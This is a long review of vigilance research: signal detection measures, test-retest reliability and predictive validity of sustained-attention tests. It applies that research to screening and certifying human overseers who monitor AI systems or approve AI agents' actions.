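# Screening and Certifying Human Overseers of AI for Sustained Vigilance

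## What vigilance is and what a test of it would have to show

Vigilance is the ability to keep watch for rare, unpredictable signals over a long period. Psychologists often call it sustained attention. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping "vigilance" for quiet watches, such as driving on an empty highway, and "sustained attention" for busy ones, such as driving in city traffic at rush hour. Sentries, radar operators and air traffic controllers depend on vigilance, as do people who supervise automated systems, whose work is largely waiting for a machine to go wrong.

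Some people may keep watch better than others. An employer's ability to identify them in advance depends on whether vigilance is a lasting characteristic of a person, a condition that changes with sleep, time on watch and motivation, or a mixture of the two. It also depends on what the employer wants the test for. The question is an old one: in May 1961, the US Army research plan *Human Factors Research on Vigilance Performance* proposed surveying Army jobs dominated by vigilance to find ways to reduce human error in critical assignments.

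### The clock test

Laboratory research on vigilance grew out of a wartime problem. British airborne radar observers patrolling the Bay of Biscay missed more of the blips that marked German submarines the longer they watched. The National Research Council chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection* points out that these observers were well trained and had every reason to try hard. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he published the first results in 1948.

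*Vigilance* (See, 2014), a review written for the managers of nuclear-site guards, describes the Mackworth clock test. Participants sat in front of a clock face with no markings while a black pointer moved 0.3 inch along the edge once a second. Occasionally it moved 0.6 inch, and participants had to press a key when they saw this double jump. Sessions lasted up to two hours. Gizmodo gives a rate of about 12 double jumps per half-hour, while *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) gives 12 in 20 minutes. On either figure, at most one movement in a hundred was a signal.

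Detection fell by about 10 percent over the first half-hour and then declined more slowly for the rest of the session. Later experiments with many other tasks showed the same pattern. The loss is typically complete 20 to 35 minutes into the watch, and at least half of it occurs in the first 15 minutes. Psychologists call this decline in detection or speed of response over time the vigilance decrement. Slower responses matter in themselves. In a 1978 study for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, 26 men and 26 women each watched a simulated, highly automated radar display for two hours. Ten signals appeared per half-hour, and participants took longer to respond as the session went on.

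Mackworth also varied the test conditions, and some of the results bear directly on hiring. Participants who took a 30-minute break after their first half-hour recovered fully. Others had to listen for a telephone while they watched, which made them worse overall, but their detection rose sharply when a phone message after an hour urged them to try harder. Neither the break nor the message changed participants' eyesight or training, so at least part of what the clock test measures is a temporary state.

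Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies that used simple visual signals and found that detection depended mainly on the observers' initial performance, the kind of signal and the length of the watch. The loss over time was small for stationary signals. Teichner complained that very few experimenters had properly measured how well their participants could detect the signal when they were expecting it. Without that measurement, a poor score after an hour could mean either that the observer stopped watching or that they could never see the signal well. Any vigilance test an employer uses needs to start with a short trial in which the observer is expecting the signal, to distinguish these two explanations.

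### Hits, false alarms and the two reasons for a miss

A watcher's hit rate is the share of real signals they report, and their false-alarm rate is the share of non-signals they wrongly report. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) sets out signal detection theory for vigilance researchers. The theory uses both rates to separate the watcher's sensitivity from their response criterion. Signals give the watcher more evidence on average than non-signals, but the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the watcher tells signals from non-signals, measured as the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The response criterion is how much evidence the watcher needs before reporting a signal.

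If the distributions are bell-shaped and equally wide, d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations. Suppose a watcher faces 100 signals and 1,000 non-signals early in a shift, and the same again at the end.

| Period | Hits | False alarms | Evidence needed (standard deviations above the average non-signal) | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
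| Start of shift | 84 | 67 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| End of shift, stricter criterion | 69 | 23 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| End of shift, lower sensitivity | 69 | 67 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

In both versions of the end of the shift, the watcher misses 31 signals, up from 16, so only the false alarms distinguish the two. In the middle row, the watcher can still tell signals from non-signals as well as before but has become more reluctant to report signals.

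Researchers have disputed since 1963 whether sensitivity or the criterion changes during a watch. That year, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory reported a stricter criterion with no loss of sensitivity, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor reported a loss of sensitivity. By 1977 most reviewers favoured the view that the criterion changes, but a 1995 meta-analysis found that sensitivity fell in the great majority of 138 experimental conditions. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces the dispute to the present.

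People on watch make very few false alarms, which can make a stricter criterion look like a loss of sensitivity. A watcher who starts with no false alarms cannot make fewer, so when that watcher becomes stricter about reporting signals, hits fall, false alarms stay at zero, and calculated sensitivity drops even though actual sensitivity has not. Lapses, moments when attention goes elsewhere and the person misses a signal or responds very late, further complicate the measurement because someone who is not looking produces neither hits nor false alarms. *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley and Yamani, 2021) compared the first and last blocks of a visual task in 99 young adults and found a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses. When another team applied the same method to a larger data set, lapses explained the apparent loss of sensitivity.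 Klein and Feltmate conclude that some measured declines in sensitivity are artefacts, but that there are no grounds for dismissing all of them.

This dispute matters to employers because a person's criterion for reporting a signal changes with circumstances. Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun showed people rows of six discs, one row every two seconds, and asked them to report any row in which one disc was slightly larger. They varied the share of such rows from 2 to 36 percent. Hits and false alarms both rose with the share. A selection test that includes many signals to get a score quickly will therefore make candidates more willing to report one than they would be on the job. According to See, sentries commonly stand six-hour watches for weeks without a significant signal.

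### Trait and state

A trait is a characteristic on which people keep their differences over months or years. A state is a condition that changes within one person over minutes, hours or days. Vigilance could involve both, and a simple way to write a person's score on a given day is

score = lasting level + today's departure from it + measurement error.

Hiring depends on an applicant's lasting level of vigilance. An employer choosing between two applicants wants to know which of them will detect more failures over the following year, and a bad night's sleep before the test distorts the comparison. A shift supervisor needs to know whether each person on the shift is alert enough to work now, so the supervisor has to detect the effects of a bad night's sleep.

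Suppose that one overseer catches 90 percent of failures when rested and 65 percent after a night without sleep, while a colleague catches 80 percent when rested and 75 percent without sleep. The first would score higher on a test of rested applicants, but a manager filling a night rota might do better with the second. Each ranking holds only for particular conditions, so an employer who tests people in one condition and deploys them in another is relying on an assumption about how performance in the two is related.

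The same tension affects the design of tests. David Dinges and John Powell introduced the Psychomotor Vigilance Test, a reaction-time test with irregular waits between signals, in 1985 because sleep researchers needed a short, portable measure that would reliably show the effects of sleep loss and whose scores would not improve with practice. A shift supervisor wants scores that change readily with sleep. In a hiring test, those changes obscure the differences between applicants unless the employer tests them all well rested or tests each of them several times. The whole case for selection depends on how well the differences between people persist from one occasion to the next, which has to be measured.

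### Four uses of a test

Screening means testing applicants before giving them a role. The employer has to show that the scores are repeatable over the time between the test and the work, and that they have predictive validity, meaning they correlate with later job performance. The correlation need not be large to be useful. If a test correlates 0.3 with job performance and the employer takes the top fifth of applicants, those hired will perform on average about 0.4 standard deviations better than the whole pool would have (assuming bell-shaped distributions). But a modest correlation is a poor guide to how any one applicant will perform, and it has to hold for the job itself. Applicants have a strong reason to concentrate for an hour on the day of a test, which they no longer have six months into a quiet job.

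Certification requires more evidence than screening. It is a formal finding that a person meets a set standard, usually valid for a fixed period, so ranking candidates correctly is not enough. The certifying body has to justify the pass mark by the harm that misses would cause at detection rates below it, and has to show that people who pass stay above it until the certificate expires. Even the first measurement is hard when signals are rare. Suppose the standard is 90 percent detection and the test has 20 signals, which would take 50 minutes at 12 signals per half-hour. A candidate must catch at least 18 to pass. Someone whose true detection rate is 80 percent has about a one-in-five chance of passing, and someone whose true rate is 90 percent has about a one-in-three chance of failing. The examiner can add signals, but then the test gets longer or the signals are no longer rare.

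A fitness-for-duty test briefly checks, before or during a shift, whether a person is alert enough to work now. Its makers can largely ignore lasting differences between people if they know each worker's normal score. They do have to show that a drop below that score predicts worse work in the following hours, and that workers cannot rouse themselves for a few minutes, pass, and then fade. In Mackworth's experiments, fresh participants lost much of their accuracy within half an hour, though they would have passed a brief test at the start. A test before the shift may detect a person who arrives tired, but the decline caused by the watch itself calls for breaks or for testing during the shift.

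Employers can also measure detection during the work itself by placing seeded test items, which are artificial signals with known right answers, among the real material. This avoids having to infer performance on the job from a laboratory score. Employers still have to show that the artificial failures resemble real ones, that workers cannot recognise them as artificial, and that each worker receives enough of them for a meaningful score. Seeding also changes the work. More signals make people readier to report one, as in Baddeley and Colquhoun's experiment, and Mackworth found that telling participants how they were doing could reduce or remove the decrement. An employer who wants good detection may welcome both effects, but they make the scores overstate how well staff would do without the seeded items.

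### Three forms of AI oversight

An overseer is a person assigned to monitor an AI system and correct or stop it. The job takes at least three forms, which place different demands on attention.

Watching a live system is the oversight task closest to Mackworth's clock. The overseer must notice a failure that may come at any moment, or not at all during the shift. The evidence can pass in seconds, and an overseer who looks away at the wrong time cannot go back to it.

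In the second form, an AI agent, a program that chooses its own steps in carrying out a task, asks permission before certain steps, such as deleting files or sending a payment. The overseer approves or refuses each request. Refusing a harmful action is a hit, and refusing a harmless one is a false alarm. The overseer knows when to look, which removes one difficulty, but the agent sets the pace. In laboratory tasks, people detect signals more slowly and less accurately when events come faster, even when the share of events that are signals stays the same. An overseer who answers hundreds of requests a day, nearly all of them harmless, also has good reason to drift towards a strict criterion for refusing and approve by habit.

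Someone reviewing finished outputs, such as a report or a block of code, can slow down, go back, or stop and resume the next day, because the material stays in place. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline over time when signals stay in view, which would make review the least affected of the three by time on watch. In an experiment with sounds, Raja Parasuraman found in 1979 that sensitivity fell only when the sounds came quickly and listeners had to judge each one against a remembered standard. A reviewer with the specification open beside the output may therefore do better than one who works from memory. But finding a subtle error in a program is very different from detecting a slightly louder tone, because it takes knowledge of programming as well as attention.

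Automation complacency, a further hazard common to all three forms, means checking an automated system too little because it usually works. Unlike the vigilance decrement, it comes from trust in the machine, so a rested overseer can show it in the first minute of a shift.

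## How repeatable a person's vigilance score is

An employer who tests applicants once assumes that the best of them will still be the best months later. Whether that is safe to assume depends on the test's reliability, the share of the variance in scores that reflects lasting differences between people rather than measurement error. A reliability of .80 means that lasting differences account for 80 percent of the variance.

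Researchers estimate reliability in two main ways. For split-half reliability, they give the test once, divide its trials into two halves, such as odd and even trials, and correlate people's scores on the two halves. Each half is noisier than the whole test because it is shorter, so they correct the correlation r upwards with the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r / (1 + r). A correlation of .80 between the halves becomes .89 for the whole test. For test-retest reliability, they retest the same people after a day, a month or a year and correlate the two sets of scores.

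A bad night's sleep lowers a person's score on both halves of a single sitting, so it raises split-half reliability just as a lasting difference between people would. The effect is gone by a retest a month later, which lowers the correlation between the two sittings. An employer who wants to know how repeatable scores will be a month later should read a split-half figure as an upper limit.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) works for any number of occasions:

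ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance within people)

Perzl, Riedl and Thomas (2023), in *Measuring Situational Cognitive Performance in the Wild*, had 46 psychology students take a smartphone version of the Psychomotor Vigilance Test (PVT) once a day for two weeks. They counted any response slower than 355 milliseconds as a lapse. In the first 30 seconds of the test, which contained eight signals, the number of lapses had a variance of 1.097 between students and 1.883 within each student from day to day. Differences between students therefore made up 1.097 / 2.980 of the total variance, an ICC of .37.

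The other 63 percent of the variance combines real changes in a student's state with noise from a very short test that has only eight signals. Perzl and colleagues estimated that 59 percent of this day-to-day variation was systematic. These figures imply that about 37 percent of the total variance came from lasting differences between students, 37 percent from a student's condition and surroundings that day, and 26 percent from noise.

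### Levels and slopes in a single sitting

The ANTI-Vea, an attention test that lasts just under 33 minutes, measures both how well people keep watch on average and how fast they get worse. Each of its six blocks has 80 trials in random order. On 48 of them, a row of five arrows appears for a fifth of a second and the participant reports which way the middle arrow points. On another 16, the signal trials, the middle arrow is out of line with the rest and the participant has to press a different key. On the remaining 16, a red countdown in milliseconds appears and the participant stops it as fast as possible, as in the PVT. Taking more than 600 milliseconds, or not responding, counts as a lapse.

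In *The ANTI-Vea-UGR Platform*, Coll-Martín, Román-Caballero and colleagues (2023) compiled split-half reliabilities from four samples of 113 to 314 people. The table gives separate reliabilities for the average over the whole session and for the slope, which is the change per block along a straight line through the six blocks. Slope figures come from only two of the samples.

| Measure | Reliability of the session average | Reliability of the slope |
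|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | .91 to .94 | .27 and .58 |
| False-alarm rate | .78 to .85 | .21 and .40 |
| Mean reaction time | .96 to .99 | .65 and .75 |
| Variability of reaction time | .71 to .88 | .54 and .65 |
| Lapses | .96 to .98 | .78 and .81 |

The standard error of measurement converts these figures into points on the test's scale. It is the typical distance between a person's observed score and their average over many repetitions of the test. It equals SD × √(1 − reliability), where SD is the standard deviation of scores across people.

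In the laboratory samples, the average hit rate was 73 percent, with a standard deviation of 17.3 points. At a reliability of .94, the standard error is 17.3 × √.06, or 4.2 points, so someone who scores 73 percent probably has a true level between 65 and 81 percent. The test can separate strong watchers from weak ones, but it can't reliably separate someone who scores 73 percent from someone who scores 77.

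The slope is far less informative. Participants lost an average of 1.9 points of hit rate per block, with a standard deviation of 3.6. At a reliability of .27, the standard error is 3.6 × √.73, or 3.1 points per block, which is larger than the average decline. For a participant with exactly the average slope, the plausible range runs from a loss of 8 points per block to a gain of 4, which amounts to a loss of 40 points to a gain of 21 between the first block and the last. Even at the higher reliability of .58, the range still includes zero change.

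Much of this noise comes from the small number of signals. With 16 signals in a block, one extra miss lowers the hit rate by 6 points. Even if someone's true hit rate stayed at 73 percent throughout, chance alone would scatter their measured slope by about 2.6 points per block.

Lapse slopes are more repeatable, perhaps because some people lapse much more as the session goes on while others barely lapse at all. But their standard error is still about 1.6 points per block, roughly the size of the average rise of 1.5 points.

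The high reliability of the overall hit rate also depends on having many signals. The ANTI-Vea presents 96 in 33 minutes, compared with about 12 per half-hour on Mackworth's clock. If a test with reliability r is made k times as long, the general Spearman–Brown formula predicts a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Cutting the signals to an eighth would therefore reduce the reliability from .94 to about .66.

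### Why a decline is harder to measure than a level

The weakness of the slopes follows from the arithmetic of subtraction and would appear in any vigilance test. Suppose that an early score and a late score each have a variance of 1, that their reliabilities average R, and that they correlate r. The difference between them has a variance of 2 − 2r. Each score brings its own error, so error makes up 2 − 2R of that variance. The remaining 2R − 2r reflects real differences in how much people decline. Dividing the real part by the total gives

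reliability of the difference = (R − r) / (1 − r)

If the two scores have an average reliability of .8 and correlate .7, the reliability of their difference is (.8 − .7) / (1 − .7), or .33. Subtraction removes what the scores have in common, mostly the person's overall level, and keeps the errors of both. A slope over six blocks has the same problem because it is also a weighted difference between late and early blocks.

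The formula implies that the more consistently people keep the same rank order during a watch, the less reliably a test can rank them by decline, which makes it harder to hire people whose vigilance lasts. Longer blocks help by raising R. If R is .9 and the correlation between early and late scores is still .7, the reliability of the difference doubles to .67, but it falls back to .33 if the correlation is .85.

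Unreliable slopes can still show that people decline on average, because individual errors cancel out in a large group. Luna, Tortajada and colleagues (2022), in *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement*, reanalysed ANTI-Vea results from 617 people and found a clear average fall in hits. They also tested a theory that people lose vigilance because they lose control over where their attention goes. The slopes for hits and for attentional control correlated only −.14. Luna and colleagues warned that most of their slope reliabilities were "problematic", so the weak correlation could reflect poor measurement as much as a weak relationship. Coll-Martín and colleagues consider the slopes good enough for research with about 292 participants, but an employer deciding on one applicant can't average out the errors across a group.

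Poor reliability also limits how well a slope can predict other measures. Apart from chance, the correlation between two measures cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. A slope with a reliability of .27 could correlate at most .52 with a perfectly reliable measure of job performance, and at most .40 with a measure whose reliability was .60.

### From one day to another

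For hiring, the more relevant studies bring people back on another day. Most of them use short tests or few participants.

Attention scores are fairly repeatable over a single day. *Measuring the Performance of Attention Networks with the Dalhousie Computerized Attention Battery* reports intraclass correlations (ICCs) above .70 for 11 of 19 scores when healthy adults took a battery of attention tasks twice, 24 hours apart.

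In *Evaluation of the reliability and validity of computerized tests of attention*, Langner, Scharnowski and colleagues (2023) tested fifteen adults in Zurich twice, a week apart. The battery included a 17-minute PVT and a continuous performance test of about 14 minutes, in which participants pressed a key for every letter except X. Participants kept the same bedtime before both sessions. Across the whole battery, reaction times were adequately repeatable, but accuracy, variability and the decline over time were not. This matches the pattern within a single sitting, but fifteen people are too few for a precise estimate. In a sample that small, a correlation of .80 is compatible with a true value from about .49 to .93.

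Viola, Cormack and colleagues report the longest PVT series in *Assessing reliability and sensitivity of the Psychomotor Vigilance Task*. They followed 25 people for up to 399 sessions over 459 days while an electrode under the skin recorded their sleep. They compared eleven scores, including the slope over trials. Measures of mean reaction time had the highest ICCs, and these stayed high as the span of sessions grew. Several of the researchers work for Cambridge Cognition, which sells cognitive tests.

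By contrast, among the students who took the PVT on their phones, mean reaction time had an ICC of only .27, even with all 48 signals (about three minutes of testing), while lapses reached .53. The low figure for reaction time is probably due to the scoring. Perzl and colleagues accepted any response up to 30 seconds, so one interruption could greatly raise a day's average but add only one lapse to the count. The students also took the test wherever they were when an alert arrived. An employer who lets applicants test themselves at home may get much less repeatable scores than those found in the laboratory.

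Lapses also roughly doubled over the two weeks. Perzl and colleagues suspect that people lost motivation because the task was dull. A retest correlation can stay high despite such a change. If everyone gets worse by the same amount, their ranking stays the same, but some may fall below a certifying body's pass mark.

The same students took the Sustained Attention to Response Task (SART), in which they pressed for every digit except 3. The ICC for wrongly pressing on a 3 rose from .17 when the digit appeared three times to .59 when it appeared fifteen times. A longer test reduces noise but not the effect of a bad day, while testing on several days reduces both. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging over three days would raise the .59 to about .81, and averaging over four days would raise the .53 for PVT lapses to about .82.

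The best evidence over a full year comes from *Assessing Long-Term Test-Retest Reliability of the CPT-IP in Schizophrenia* (Hahn, Vollath and colleagues, 2014). Its comparison group of 47 healthy adults took the same test twice, a year apart. A four-digit number or a shape flashed up every second, and they had to respond whenever two in a row were identical. The number and shape versions each had 300 trials, a fifth of which were targets.

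| Measure | Correlation over a year, digits | Correlation over a year, shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (d′) | .81 | .73 |
| Hit rate | .71 | .60 |
| Mean reaction time | .74 | .73 |
| Response criterion | .37 | .64 |

Sensitivity was quite repeatable for a five-minute test. The response criterion was less stable, at least with digits, which fits the evidence that people adjust it to circumstances. Hit rate depends on both, so its repeatability on the digit version fell between theirs. Its standard deviation was 18 points and its correlation over the year was .71, which gives a standard error of 9.7 points. That is more than twice the 4.2 points for hit rate within one sitting of the ANTI-Vea, although the two tests differ in length and content. Hahn and colleagues also cite a 1988 study of 120 healthy people that found moderate to good correlations for sensitivity over a year and a half.

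Correlations between the same people's SART scores a year or more apart are hard to find. Irish researchers have the data to calculate one. *Longitudinal Study on Sustained Attention to Response Task (SART)* draws on a population study that gave the test to the same people four years apart, and uses the results to group participants by mobility and cognitive decline. Long-term correlations are similarly hard to find for the gradCPT, in which photographs fade into one another every 0.8 seconds and participants press a button for cities but not for mountains. *The Infraslow Frequency Oscillatory Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation* describes the gradCPT's reliability as very high, but reliability measured in a single sitting would not show whether people keep the same rank order over months.

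There is also little evidence that the same people decline steeply each time. Coll-Martín and colleagues describe an unpublished study in which 20 people took the ANTI-Vea ten times and the average decline stayed much the same, but that could happen even if different people declined on different days. Differences between people in PVT lapses are more consistent under sleep deprivation. *Individual differences in physiologic measures are stable across repeated exposures* reports an ICC of .79 for these differences over two sleepless nights.

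### Consistency of attention across tasks

A lasting ability to pay attention should show up in more than one test. Researchers look for it in latent-variable studies by giving people several tasks and estimating what the scores have in common, which filters out much of the error and the effect of skills specific to each task.

Unsworth (2015), in *Consistency of attentional control as an important cognitive trait*, applied this method to the variability of people's reaction times. The measure was each person's standard deviation divided by their mean, so that slow people did not count as erratic just because they were slow. In the first of three data sets, 181 students took the PVT and three tasks that require ignoring a distraction, such as naming the colour of a word that spells a different colour. They also took two tests in which they told words from non-words.

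A single factor for consistency fitted the results poorly. Two factors, one for the attention tasks and one for the word tasks, fitted acceptably and correlated only .33. Students with steadier attention tended to have better working memory, long-term memory and reasoning, even after allowing for average speed. In the second data set, less consistent students recorded more everyday attention lapses in a diary, and in the third they reported more mind-wandering. Unsworth concluded that the ability to allocate attention consistently is an important cognitive trait.

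The case is weaker for any one test. Consistency on the PVT correlated only .16 to .25 with consistency on the other three attention tasks. Correcting for unreliability raises these correlations to about .21 to .35, so most of what makes a person steady on the PVT is specific to that test. In the third data set, consistency was also largely the same thing as overall skill at controlling attention, so there was little sign of a separate ability to stay steady.

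The students took all four attention tasks on the same day, so some of the correlation among the tasks could reflect that day's sleep or mood. The word tests offer a rough check, because the students took one on each of two days. The word test taken on the same day as the attention tasks correlated more strongly with the three distraction tasks (.31, .24 and .17) than the other word test did (.19, .07 and .06). The PVT showed no such difference. However, students who were steadier on the attention tasks also tended to have better working memory when tested on the other day, which a passing mood would not readily explain.

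Welhaf and Kane (2023), in *A Nomothetic Span Approach to the Construct Validation of Sustained Attention Consistency*, reanalysed two studies that had measured both reaction-time variability and mind-wandering, which researchers assess by interrupting participants and asking what they were just thinking about. Each measure has its own faults. A sneeze can slow a response, and people may report mind-wandering because they have just noticed a mistake. Welhaf and Kane argued that what the two measures share should be a purer measure of consistency.

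Welhaf and Kane found such a common factor, and people who scored well on it had better working memory and reported fewer everyday cognitive failures. But the factor was also related to how motivated and alert people felt at the time, so it probably reflects their temporary state as well as a lasting trait. The statistical model that gave the strongest evidence for a specific ability also depended more than its rival on which outliers the researchers excluded. Welhaf and Kane distinguished moment-to-moment consistency from decline over a watch, and their results support a lasting difference between people only in consistency.

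### Fluctuation within a person

Even steady people drift in and out of attention. *Models of sustained attention* (Esterman and Rothlein, 2019) describes how researchers track this with the gradCPT, a test in which participants respond about once a second. People alternate between stretches of even reaction times with few errors and stretches of erratic reaction times with more errors. These swings are largely independent of the gradual decline in performance over the session.

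Consistency could still be a trait despite these swings in attention, because some people may drift more often than others year after year. But a test that identifies those people cannot predict when any of them will drift. An overseer who is attentive 95 percent of the time will still miss a brief failure that occurs in the other 5 percent.

Esterman and Rothlein attribute the fluctuations to several causes, including too little or too much arousal, mind-wandering and the value people place on the task. Motivation also strongly affects the decline. In *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement*, 36 people took the gradCPT twice, once with small continuous losses at stake and once with the prospect of a large loss, half of them in each order. Their performance declined less when they faced the large loss. How quickly a person's performance declines on a selection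 test may therefore depend on how badly they want the job.

People also differ in whether their performance improves or declines during a task. In *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* (2023), McGarry, Neilson and colleagues asked 32 people to watch a pressure gauge for three ten-minute blocks and report small movements of the needle. Performance fell on average, but between a third and two thirds of participants improved from the first block to the last. McGarry and colleagues made this comparison after the fact and treated it as descriptive.

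Some of that improvement must be chance. Half the participants saw only 15 signals per block, so one more hit raised the hit rate by almost 7 points. If slopes follow a bell curve, the ANTI-Vea figures imply that about 30 percent of participants would appear to improve, but only about 16 percent would really be improving at a reliability of .27, and about 25 percent at .58. So some people probably do hold steady or get better during a half-hour watch, but one session cannot reliably identify them.

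### Which parts behave like a trait

The evidence for repeatability is strongest for overall performance. People's rankings largely hold for sensitivity over a year, and for reaction time when they take the test under controlled conditions. But a stable score may reflect a skill that the particular test requires rather than the ability to keep watch. Someone with sharp eyesight will do well at spotting displaced arrows every time, and someone with a good memory for numbers will do well at matching four-digit ones.

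Teichner called for comparing people's scores on watch with their scores when they are expecting the signal. This would isolate the loss due to vigilance, but it would produce a difference score, which tends to be unreliable. It is better to use signals that any alert person can see, so that nearly every miss or slow response reflects attention. The countdown in the ANTI-Vea works this way, and its lapse scores were among the most reliable in the test for both level and slope. Whether they repeat as well over months is not yet known.

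Consistency of attention is partly a trait, though a single task measures it poorly. The response criterion is less dependable. Performance declines over a watch on average, but the evidence that the same people decline most each time is weak, so the decline can't yet be considered a trait. An employer hiring for long watches would do better to compare applicants' lapses averaged over several days than to choose whoever declines least in a single session.

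## Which tests predict vigilance on another task

A repeatable score is useful to an employer only if the people who score well also keep watch well at work. Predictive validity is the correlation between test scores and later performance, which in vigilance research usually means performance on a longer laboratory task rather than in a job. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variance in performance that the test accounts for, so a correlation of .30 accounts for 9 percent and a correlation of .60 accounts for 36 percent.

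Errors of measurement shrink the correlation, an effect called attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the performance measure)

The true correlation between a test and performance on a task is the one researchers would find if they could measure both without error. In a simulated radar task that the FAA ran in 1980, participants' mean response times had a reliability of .76, but their single slowest responses had a reliability of only .29. A test with a reliability of .80 and a true correlation of .50 with each measure would correlate .39 with mean response time and .24 with slowest response. A researcher who recorded only the slowest response would therefore find that the test explained less than half as much variance as one who recorded the mean.

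Dividing the correlation by the square root of a measure's reliability undoes the shrinkage caused by errors in that measure. An employer can fairly correct for errors in the performance record, because the aim is to predict how well people really work. Correcting for errors in the test as well would overstate how well it predicts performance, since the employer has to choose between applicants on the scores they actually get.

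### The search for a single predictor

For decades psychologists looked for a single characteristic that distinguishes good watchers, and most of their studies examined one characteristic at a time. *Vigilant Warrior™* (Weldon and Shingledecker, 2009) lists findings that introverts stay vigilant better than extraverts, optimists better than pessimists, and people who are seldom bored or absent-minded better than those who often are.

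The FAA's 1980 experiment tried a wider range of tests. Its report, *An Exploratory Investigation of Various Assessment Instruments as Correlates of Complex Visual Monitoring Performance* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1980), describes two earlier attempts on a similar scale. In 1960 a team led by J. J. McGrath gave 54 men a US Navy aptitude battery, personality questionnaires and tests of persistence, then had them keep watch for 32 one-hour sessions. Several tests correlated with detection. The team then cross-validated these tests by checking whether the relationships held in a second study. The only one that held was for a test of how persistently people will put dots inside rows of printed Os.

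In 1971 W. L. Waag tested 67 measures on 478 people. Nineteen had low but significant correlations with detection. The best, sex, accounted for 4 percent of the variance (women did better), and twelve measures together accounted for 16 percent (a correlation of .40). Some of that is luck, because the best 12 of 67 uncorrelated measures would appear to account for about 9 percent in a sample of that size even if none predicted anything. But chance would have produced only three or four significant correlations, so a few of the relationships were probably real.

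Thackray and Touchstone tested 26 men and 19 women aged 18 to 29. They collected most of their 28 measures in a three-hour morning session, including extraversion, impulsivity, sensation seeking, the O-dotting test and a search for a single letter I among 111 Ts. After lunch, participants watched a simulated radar display for two hours and pressed a button whenever an aircraft's altitude reading went outside the permitted range, which happened ten times per half-hour. Nearly half of them missed nothing, so misses could not distinguish good watchers from bad, and the researchers used response times instead.

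They compared the ten people who slowed most over the two hours with the ten who slowed least, and counted any difference with a probability below 10 percent as significant. Six of the 28 measures differed significantly between the groups, when about three would be expected to by chance. When they compared the ten slowest people overall with the ten fastest, only two measures differed significantly, both from the letter search. The O-dotting test, the only one that held up in McGrath's study, showed no significant difference in either comparison.

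The letter search was the best predictor of radar performance across the whole group. Missed letters correlated .36 with mean response time on the radar task, and false reports correlated .42. Correcting the .42 for the reliability of the response times, which was .76, raises it to .48. So even if response times had been measured without error, false reports would have left more than three quarters of their variance unexplained. Thackray and Touchstone concluded that none of their measures would be useful alone.

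Later work has mostly agreed. In *Individual differences in vigilance* (2010), Shaw, Matthews and colleagues had 210 people perform one of two demanding visual tasks. Personality traits predicted performance only weakly, although extraverts did somewhat worse. In *The Effects Of Individual Differences On Vigilance Training And Performance* (2014), Teo, Schmidt and colleagues examined six traits, including boredom proneness and conscientiousness, and found that they generally affected neither performance nor how much people benefited from training. In a 1982 book, Roy Davies and Raja Parasuraman called the practical implications of research on individual differences "disappointing". In *Selection For Vigilance Assignments* (2011), Reinerman-Jones, Matthews and colleagues reviewed selection by sensory acuity, aptitude, sex, age and personality, and judged these approaches ineffective.

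One reason may be that personality affects vigilance indirectly. Shaw and colleagues found that traits were related to how people felt during the task, and that those feelings were related to detection. When both relationships are modest, a trait predicts detection very weakly. For example, if a trait correlates .30 with how engaged people feel, engagement correlates .40 with detection, and the trait has no other influence, then the trait correlates only .12 with detection and explains less than 2 percent of the variance.

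### How far one vigilance task predicts another

Performance on a watch predicts later performance on the same watch fairly well. In a 1950 report, Norman Mackworth found that people who detected 92 percent of signals in the first hour averaged 87 percent over the next three, while those who began at 70 percent fell below 50. In 1960, other researchers found that differences between people persisted from session to session but not from one type of task to another, which led them to doubt that a general ability to keep watch exists. Later studies found fairly high correlations between tasks, provided the tasks were of the same type and about equally difficult.

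The most studied distinction is between simultaneous and successive tasks. In a simultaneous task, everything needed to recognise a signal is in view, as when one of two lines is longer than the other. In a successive task, the observer must compare what is in view with a remembered standard, as when both lines are longer than usual. Parasuraman and Davies reported in 1977 that people's scores on two tasks correlated more strongly when the tasks were of the same kind.

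Matthews, Davies and Holley tested whether successive and simultaneous tasks also have different predictors in three studies published as *Cognitive Predictors of Vigilance* (1993). They measured how quickly and accurately people could search a display for a target when the search took deliberate effort. These scores predicted sensitivity on three out of four successive tasks but only one out of four simultaneous tasks. The researchers had expected such a difference because they thought successive tasks draw more heavily on limited attention. They found few predictors of the decline over time, "possibly for statistical reasons", which is to be expected because measures of each person's decline are unreliable. They also suspected that short cognitive tests could never predict much of the variation in vigilance between people.

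*Task Engagement and Attentional Resources* (Matthews, Warm and Smith, 2017) compared the two kinds of task directly. Students at the University of Dundee performed each for 12 minutes. Pairs of flickering lines appeared once a second, and a quarter of the pairs contained a signal, meaning that one or both lines were 20 percent longer than the rest. Among the 220 students who finished, hit rates on the two tasks correlated .59, so each accounted for 35 percent of the variance in the other. A model with a separate factor for each task fitted the data much better than one with a single general vigilance factor.

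For an employer, .59 is optimistic. The two tasks used the same lines at the same speed, and the students did them one after the other, in the same mood and after the same night's sleep. Tasks with less in common give much lower figures, as Unsworth found with the PVT and three other attention tasks. Wendy Darr had 68 students do a simulated monitoring task and a simulated inspection task, and likewise concluded that the value of personality and cognitive predictors may depend on the task.

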